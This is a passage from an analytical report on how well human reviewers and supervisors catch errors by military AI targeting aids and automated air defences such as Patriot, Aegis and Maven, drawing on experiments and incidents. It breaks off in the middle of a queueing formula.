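A useful reviewer rejects wrong recommendations much more often than right ones, so the share of errors a reviewer catches is not enough to judge them by. If 10 of 100 recommendations were wrong, someone who rejected 80 at random would, on average, catch 8 of the 10 errors but also reject 72 of the 90 real targets. Of the 20 recommendations left, 2 would be wrong, so the list would be no more accurate than before.

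Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to, because two people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 3 of 10 errors are obvious in the image and the other 7 are invisible because the image is out of date. Both reviewers catch the same 3, so adding the second still leaves 7 undetected. If each reviewer missed 70% of errors independently, both would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, or 4.9 of the 10 on average.

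| Catch rate of each reviewer | Errors left by one reviewer | Errors left by two, if their misses are independent | Errors left by two, if they miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 30% | 7 | 4.9 | 7 |

Most real pairs of reviewers will probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of 4 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 6 hard ones, the average catch rate is still 30%. Together they miss an average of 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 5.5 errors. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer works as carefully after learning that a colleague has already approved the target. A second reviewer with a different source, such as a recent radar image, could catch errors that nobody can see on the first screen.

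### Experiments with civilians

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use military automation, tested decision aids for planning missile strikes. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked participants to match Tomahawk missiles with missions, expecting them to rely more on automation when they had less time. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their strategies for solving the problem showed no statistically significant change. An earlier test of an aid for redirecting Tomahawks found signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve performance.

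*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

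Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for participants with no background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

These figures measure influence rather than bias, since switching to a right answer counts the same as switching to a wrong one. The participants also had good reason to want help, because they got only 53% of the answers right in five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, barely better than chance.

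Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

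When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58% of cases and the online participants in 67%. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% among the online participants. The robot had the same influence in the room as on a screen, and a plain machine that replied by text box had almost as much influence as a humanlike one. Participants changed their answers more often when they were unsure of their first answer or thought the robot was intelligent. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

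Participants in the experiment couldn't check the symbol again because it had disappeared. They could only weigh an uncertain memory against a partner that seemed capable, and nobody told them how often that partner had been wrong, so it is understandable that they deferred. An analyst who never learns which past detections were false similarly has little basis for judging the software's reliability, but can at least look at the image again.

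### Experiments with military participants

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. In rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

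Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated share of answers that would switch to match it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

More wrong advice got through than the 8.3% switching rate suggests, because some cadets had already made the same mistake and had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If both groups did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets ended up agreeing with roughly 31% of the wrong advice (23% through their own mistakes and 8% by switching) and the public with about 66%. The true figures are probably higher because the test was harder. On this rough estimate, most of the gap between the groups comes from skill at recognising aircraft, and less from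 resistance to bad advice.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so about 520 of the easier rounds would have had it. The paper bases its percentages for cadets on 516 rounds, so they seem to include those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

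*Black Box Warfare* (Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) came closer to real targeting by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a detailed replica of an AI targeting aid. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias.

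This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, but it doesn't show that they can detect errors. A soldier who distrusts all software will stop some wrong strikes and some right ones, as the random reviewer did in the arithmetic above. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment on the study under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

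A project published by the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people working with a decision aid do not always take its data into account. Earlier research had relied on surveys alone, so the project recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Users who ignore the data can't be misled by a false detection, but they also don't benefit from a correct warning about civilians.

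### From experiments to a targeting cell

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a survey of the public suited their question because ordinary people and military staff should not differ on a simple identification task. The later cadet study weakens that argument, since the cadets were better at the task and less easily misled. Studies of the public can show that people defer and what makes them defer more, but they are a poor guide to how often trained staff defer.

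Research outside the military suggests the same. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts. Staff who expect to answer for a strike may therefore check more carefully than online workers do.

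Other differences make reviewing harder in the field than in the laboratory. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, while an analyst may review detections for a whole shift. Press reports have described approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no force would accept from its software.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If, for example, better software cut wrong recommendations from 10 per 100 to 2, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 30% as a result, the errors missed would fall only from 2 per 100 to 1.4. A force that tests its reviewers on difficult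 images, with wrong recommendations for half of them, could greatly overestimate the share of errors they will catch at work.

Cadets are not targeting staff either. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the cadet study, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". No published experiment seems to have measured how many wrong recommendations experienced targeting officers catch when they use their own tools and sources.

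### Recording a judgement first

Talbert proposes that software show its recommendation but hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. Otherwise the score can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. An analyst who sees 0.97 beside a blurred shape may look for reasons to call it a tank. Talbert calls the effect well documented, but he reports no test of his proposal in targeting.

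Holbrook and colleagues' experiment used a stricter version, in which participants committed to a judgement before they saw any recommendation. Most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Recording a judgement first is therefore not enough when the reviewer has nothing to check afterwards. It is more promising when the reviewer can still consult the image and other sources, because a disagreement with the machine can then prompt a second look.

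Revealing the score only after the analyst's first judgement, as Talbert suggests, creates a useful record. A supervisor could count how often analysts change their minds after seeing the score, and how often the change is for the better. The delay slows the review, and hiding a low score withholds a warning that might have made the analyst look harder, but revealing the score afterwards restores that warning.

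Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others in which overtrust in AI fell when people were made to think analytically, through measures such as a waiting period before the AI's advice appeared or showing the advice only on request. But that study was about planning healthy meals, and nobody has shown that the same effect occurs in a command post.

### Separating the finder from the authoriser

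Talbert also recommends that, where resources permit, the person who locates a target with AI should not authorise the strike. He notes that US dynamic targeting already works this way in most cases. Small units could use a short break or a second check instead. He concedes that separating the two roles can strain manpower and add delay.

A separate authoriser has no personal stake in the target the analyst found, which may make refusal easier. But if the authoriser sees only the analyst's screen, an out-of-date image will mislead both. Under minimal involvement, the two roles are already separate because software finds the target, but the officer still has no independent evidence.

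Talbert wants the decision-maker to state in one sentence, before a strike, why the target meets the criteria at that moment. He also wants challenging a target to be as easy as accepting it, with quick access to the source data. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) likewise treats screen design as an ethical matter, because decision aids are especially vulnerable to accountability problems.

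The sentence would be more useful if it had to name evidence that did not come from the software, such as "the forward observer sees a gun barrel" rather than "the model scored it 0.94". Talbert expects that people under pressure will find ways around his safeguards or treat them as a formality. He would relax some of them in missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal.

### Planted errors and audits

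A force can test reviewers during normal work by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airport security does something similar, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If an analyst catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%, and the true rate probably lies between about 19% and 44%. Planting correct recommendations as well would show how often the analyst rejects real targets.

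The planted errors must resemble the software's real mistakes. Reviewers who catch a cow labelled as a tank may still miss a well-made decoy. The system also has to remove every planted target before it reaches an officer who has weapons available, so the final authorisation is safer to test in exercises. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of the military experiments tested this.

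Audits can find errors that reviewers let through. A separate team checks a random sample of approved targets, with more time and different sources. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, the team must check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. If a strike can wait, the team can check the target first. After a strike, an audit can only help prevent future mistakes, and the weapon may have destroyed the evidence.

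### Training and explanations

The cadets' results are encouraging for training but do not prove that it works. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and the cadets knew more about it than the public did. But they also volunteered in return for a small course bonus and took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't identify the cause. An experiment that randomly assigned officers to different courses could do so.

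The content of the training matters. Among the general public, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. If their background caused this, a one-day introduction could make some staff more trusting without teaching them when to doubt. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment they were unrelated to the quality of the advice, and a real supplier's assurances can also be misleading. Practice on the software's actual mistakes would teach staff when to doubt it. Much of the cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft, so practice without the software should help too.

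Explanations of the software's output have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap in approval between recommendations from software and those from human intelligence officers. Explainable features also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the study's abstract. More approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompted users to verify the output themselves. A link to the original image and the time it was taken is more useful for that than a paragraph of reasons generated by the same software.

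### Whether a late human check is worth having

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that late human intervention is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in lethal decisions. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They must judge each van by its movements, timing and departure from local habits. Santoro reasons that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier, and that a soldier relying instead on intuition under stress has a poor basis for overruling the machine. He answers the objection that every battle is new by arguing that a situation too unusual for a well-trained model will probably confuse a tired operator as well.

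Santoro therefore wants people to decide before deployment how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and then to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. Witnesses who spoke to Congress in September 2026 shared his doubts about the final approval, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to another article from the Modern War Institute, commanders must keep the final decision on lethal force and use AI as a tool, not a substitute for their judgement. That claim about who should decide does not establish how many errors commanders will catch.

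Santoro's argument is convincing for an operator who has seconds to decide and, as he puts it, no more information than the system. It is much weaker when the reviewer can get information the system lacks. A radio call to a patrol that has just searched the van may settle the question, however good the model is. Engineers could in principle give the model the patrol's report, but they may not have done so.

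His alternative also depends on individual checks. People can balance the two kinds of error in advance only if they know how often the software makes each one. Assumptions about those rates can be very wrong, as with the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. People monitoring the system for failures also need some verified cases to compare with its output, which reviewers can supply by checking individual targets against independent evidence.

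Even a reviewer who catches 30% of errors removes 3 of the 10 wrong targets in the example, provided that nobody else becomes less careful because of the review. If the developers test less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch mistakes, and wrong recommendations rise from 10 to 15, the same reviewer leaves 10.5, slightly more than the 10 the original software would have produced with no reviewer.

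## Supervising a system that acts unless a person stops it

A supervisor on the loop who hesitates lets the attack go ahead. Distraction, confusion and a broken radio all have the same effect.

Silence also leaves little evidence of how well people supervise. A force that records very few vetoes may have excellent software or inattentive supervisors.

### The time budget for a veto

A veto is real only if the supervisor can finish four tasks before the effect becomes irreversible:

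time to notice + understand + decide + transmit the stop < time available

A supervisor's time to intervene starts when evidence of a mistake first reaches them, which may be long after the machine chose the target. The last moment to intervene depends on the weapon. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so a crew must stop it before firing. A crew operating Patriot, the American air-defence missile, can still abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years.

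Suppose a supervisor has 20 seconds to stop the system. Noticing the alert takes 4 seconds, understanding it takes 10, deciding takes 3, and the stop command takes 2 to reach the weapon. These steps take 19 seconds in total, leaving 1 second to spare.

If these figures are averages, one second is far too little. If the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the stop would arrive too late about 40% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, the supervisor would need an average of about 13.4 seconds.

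Suppose a second alert appears at the same moment as the first. The supervisor notices both in the first 4 seconds and finishes with the first at 19 seconds. The second takes another 15 seconds, so the command to stop the second attack arrives at 34 seconds, which is 14 seconds too late. The system attacks the second target, whereas under compulsory review it would have waited for the supervisor. To stop both attacks in turn, the supervisor would have to understand each alert in under 3 seconds.

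Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports, citing laboratory research, that people with less than roughly 3 seconds cannot form even a minimally effective picture of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about 7 seconds. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars, so the figures are only a rough guide to air defence.

A button that halts every engagement would help with simultaneous alerts because the supervisor would not need to understand each one before pressing it. The stop could then arrive after 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 seconds. The button would also halt correct engagements, though. That does little harm if the target is a parked vehicle that the force can attack later, but it could mean losing a ship that has a missile closing on it.

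### Boredom and the number of systems

The figure of 4 seconds for noticing is for an alert supervisor. In 2004 Michael Vane, the American general in charge of Army air defence training, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation".

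Hawley's answer was that people find it very hard to stay highly alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens. Operators who have been watching a system instead of controlling it also notice problems later and take longer to resume control. In the example, the veto would fail if the operator noticed the problem just 2 seconds later.

Hawley also argues that more automation does not reduce the need for training. Supervisors need to know how the software reaches its decisions, and they have fewer chances to practise. Simulators help, but it is hard to design training for the extreme situations where intervention matters most. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

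A supervisor may also have to watch several systems. The defence company Anduril advertises teams of drones under one human operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator of its Altius drone still makes the final decision on each target, so the person operating a team of drones may be in the loop for the attack itself.

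No fixed number of drones per supervisor is safe, because the burden depends on how often they need attention and whether they need it at the same time. Suppose each drone raises an alert once every five minutes on average, at random, and each alert takes 19 seconds to handle. If the alerts came neatly one after another, a supervisor could handle 15 drones. With random timing, the chance that another alert arrives during those 19 seconds is:

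- about 6% with two drones
- about 22% with five drones
- about 59% with 15 drones

These figures are optimistic for combat, where an enemy can attack from several directions at once and make the alerts coincide.

Reducing the number of alerts also has a drawback, because supervisors may know less about what the system is doing. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, put eight soldiers into a virtual-reality search and rescue mission with unarmed robots. Some soldiers did not want control to mean approving many of the robots' actions, but participants also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The test was small and measured the soldiers' impressions, so it cannot establish how many robots they could supervise safely.

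### When the link fails

A weapon that needs approval for each attack can't attack if its communications link to its operator breaks, but one that needs only supervision can still work without its supervisor. Designers of supervised weapons therefore have to choose what the weapon does when the link breaks.

| Default after the link fails | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Abort or return | No attack happens without a supervisor | An enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming its radio |
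| Continue only against a target that a person has already chosen | Jamming in the last moments does not save the target | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians arrive |
| Continue to search and attack | The weapon works through long periods of jamming | No human is in or on the loop |

Weapons with the second default already exist. The Switchblade 600 is a drone that circles until its operator picks a target. According to Just Security, early versions could pursue that target after losing the connection. Weapons with the third default may also exist. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

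ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for removing people from the decision. It adds that unintended attacks and escalation are also most likely then, because nobody can recall the weapon. Under the third default, an enemy can end human supervision of the weapon by jamming the link.

Designers can make the weapon depend on a permission that expires after, say, ten seconds, so that the weapon stops unless the supervisor renews the permission. A wrong engagement could still continue for up to ten seconds, and jamming would disable the weapon. The supervisor must also renew the permission deliberately, because a signal that the console sends automatically shows only that the radio works.

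### How air defences divide the work

Air and missile defence has the longest record of this kind of supervision, because missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to direct every step. Three American systems divide the work between crew and machine differently.

| System | What the machine can do | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, which fires interceptor missiles from the ground | It classifies objects and, in automatic mode, fires unless the crew halts it | It chooses the mode, authorises each engagement in semi-automatic mode and can abort a missile in flight |
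| Aegis, a warship's radar and missile system | It tracks many objects at once and can follow prepared rules for automatic action | It writes the rules before deployment, and the captain activates them |
| Phalanx, a warship's last-resort gun | In automatic mode, it fires at incoming missiles | It chooses the mode |

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot system, has described the crew's power to override it as "man-in-the-loop". In automatic mode, however, the crew is on the loop.

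On ships with Aegis, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares several packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) present this as a way to adapt a system to its context. They also expect that as such systems succeed, people will move first into supervision and eventually into the role of a "killswitch operator". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot and Aegis to show how an organisation's policies and procedures affect reliance on automation.

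Engineers adapted the rules for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where software can more easily mistake an aircraft for a missile.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war with too much confidence in the mode. He described the known dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

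### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the Patriot crew fired because it believed it was acting in self-defence.

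According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, three times the 19 seconds in the example. ARI gives less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but Hawley's report does not contain that figure. The inquiry had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is more reliable.

More time to decide would probably have saved the Tornado if the crew had used it. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also lacked information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through another battery. The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had failed without the airmen knowing, and the battery had not loaded the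 codes for a second means of identification.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by putting the launchers on standby. Patriot could still select a target in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, so in effect the system again needed a person's approval to fire, where before a person could only veto.

The new check failed because an order to ready the launchers also allowed them to fire. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The launchers were in automatic mode, so the first one available fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor instead destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

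An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn more generally that a supervisor without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot air defense system's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor fit for the Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended that operators have more oversight and control.

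It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight interceptions and a probable ninth. This is a strong reason not to remove the automation altogether. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get permission, and that no more ballistic missiles came during the campaign.

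### Failures under manual control

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, ordered the missile launch. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

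Aegis collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The crew had also labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter, probably because a receiver picked up a military identification signal from another aircraft. An operator had to move the receiver's search area by hand to keep it on the airliner.

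In his endorsement of the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The official record therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as people rejecting a correct identification by the machine. The crew misread accurate measurements, so it is far from certain that an automatic mode would have spared the airliner, which already had the label "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14.

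The chairman defended Rogers's decision and doubted that the false reports of descent had determined it, but he recommended studying a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and Patriot disasters to the way the military developed its software. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew (2017) argues that a command system can undermine a commander's moral agency if it prevents the commander from finding out whether information is true. Rogers had to act on reports that the aircraft was an F-14 and was descending, with almost no time to check them.

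A weapon under manual control can also fail to fire when needed. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Navy Matters (2025), a blog that discusses a book on the attack, says the ship's officers had left its Phalanx gun in manual mode to avoid shooting something down by accident, and the gun did not fire.

In a more recent case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Commanders saw the danger too late for the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire to help, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and that its data links were degraded. Investigators also criticised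 the lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

### Whether supervision collapses in combat

In April 2026 ARI argued that supervision on the loop collapses into rubber-stamping under realistic combat conditions. Its argument has three premises:

1. People under pressure defer to machines.
2. Combat leaves them too little time to understand what the machine is doing.
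3. Machine-learning software fails without warning in unfamiliar conditions, so someone has to catch its errors.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, since automation bias varies with training and the task. The second premise is true of weapons that must react within seconds, but a drone that circles for ten minutes before it dives may leave a person plenty of time to stop it. The Tornado case, in which the crew had a minute, shows that a crew can also fail when it has enough time. The third premise supports supervision only if the person can detect errors that the software missed, which requires independent evidence.

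ARI's conclusion therefore holds when the time available is shorter than the time budget or when the supervisor sees only the machine's conclusions, but not for every supervised system. A force can test for both conditions by planting errors in exercises.

To protect human judgement, ARI proposes that the law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. It calls this a conservative minimum that does not guarantee good oversight. But it also writes that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless with ten seconds or less. In the 20-second example, five seconds would be enough to notice the alert and spend one second trying to understand it.

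What the system does when nobody acts matters more than the extra seconds. If a person must approve an attack and time runs out, the system does not fire. That is the right result when the target is a vehicle that threatens nobody, but it fails to defend a ship under missile attack. ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems like the ship's. Hawley likewise accepts nearly autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because operators who tried to control each engagement could be overwhelmed.

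### Control by limits set before use

A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that limits set beforehand on a weapon's area of operation, duration and type of target can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon live. Van Diggelen and colleagues call decisions made in advance "prior control". They note that people who decide early have more time to think but know less about the situation in which the weapon will act. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping live control for late changes.

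For limits alone to be enough, four conditions have to hold.

**The weapon must recognise the permitted type of target reliably.** Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire autonomously at missiles, comes close to meeting this condition. Crews use its autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. In the Tornado case, the Patriot system defined its target too broadly. Its software contained criteria for anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry concluded that these should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

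**The situation must stay much the same until the limits expire.** An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original decision still covers each tank, or who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. Civilians move too, and a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a road that was empty at launch may be busy when the weapon arrives. With a two-minute limit, only cars within about 1.3 kilometres could reach the same spot at that speed.

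The weapon must stay within its set limits, but jamming can make it misjudge its position and cross a geographic boundary. A time limit is more robust because the weapon can enforce it with an internal clock.

**A person with enough knowledge and authority must set the limits and be accountable for them.** With the Aegis review board, a crew can do this without the pressure of combat. But a person can limit the type of target, the area and the duration and still know very little about what the weapon will attack, as with "any armoured vehicle in this district until tonight".

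The legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. A commander who relies on limits alone must be confident at launch that no reason to cancel will arise before those limits expire. That confidence may be reasonable for a few seconds of fire over open sea, but hardly for a drone that searches a village road for 20 minutes.

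## Machine speed, review queues and staffing

How long a reviewer can look at a target depends on how many others are waiting. If software sends 1,000 targets an hour to 20 reviewers, each reviewer has 72 seconds per target:

time per target = reviewers × 3,600 seconds / targets per hour

If 20 people split 1,000 targets an hour between them, they have 72 seconds to review each one. If 80% of the targets skip review, 200 an hour remain, and the time for each rises to six minutes. The figures of 20 people and 1,000 targets both appear in published accounts of Maven, but they describe different things, and nobody has reported 20 people reviewing 1,000 targets in an hour.

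### What Maven's figures count

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | An Army goal |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets the system could process | A journalist's reporting |
| About 20 people, against more than 2,000 | Staff of a whole targeting cell | An exercise, compared with the 2003 Iraq war |
| 267 in a day | Possible targets passed to Ukraine | The record for one Army corps |
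| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck in Iran | A think tank's estimate |

By 2024, Army leaders hoped that units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software platform. Whitworth repeated the figure in May 2025 and also called it a vision, according to MeriTalk. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* instead gives 1,000 an hour as the number of targets Maven can already nominate for strikes. Software could nominate that many targets even if nobody had time to make a decision about each one.

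Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to figures from Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Spread over 24 hours, 5,000 is about 208 an hour, a fifth of the Army's goal. "Process" could mean anything from detecting an object to preparing a strike on it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who spoke of a fivefold increase in targeting speed, so the two sources may repeat the same claim.

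The staffing figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Newcastle University (2026) describes this as reducing a team of 2,000 to 20, but these were two different organisations, one in an exercise and the other in a war. Probasco omits operational details and gives no error rate for the comparison. The 20 people were the whole cell, so if they covered a full day in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time. At 1,000 targets an hour, each would have about 25 seconds per target, even if they did nothing but review.

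Actual rates have been lower. Kraus writes that the corps passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that, after three weeks, the US campaign against Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). These rates may reflect a shortage of weapons or of worthwhile targets as much as the time spent checking.

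The time a person spends on each decision would be the most useful figure, but it is not public. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said the military would have to disclose it before anyone could judge whether fast decisions are checked enough. She did find out that Maven's developers counted six points at which a human took part in the process in 2023 and 2024. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor.

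### How a review queue grows

An average of 72 seconds per target assumes that a new target arrives exactly when a reviewer becomes free. Real targets arrive irregularly, so reviewers are sometimes idle and at other times have several targets waiting. Engineers use a standard model for this, originally developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that items arrive at random, that the time each takes varies randomly around an average, and that the next free reviewer takes the item that has waited longest. The average wait is:

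wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of items arriving per hour, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number each can finish per hour, and P is the chance that all the reviewers are busy when an item arrives. With a = λ/μ, the model gives P as:

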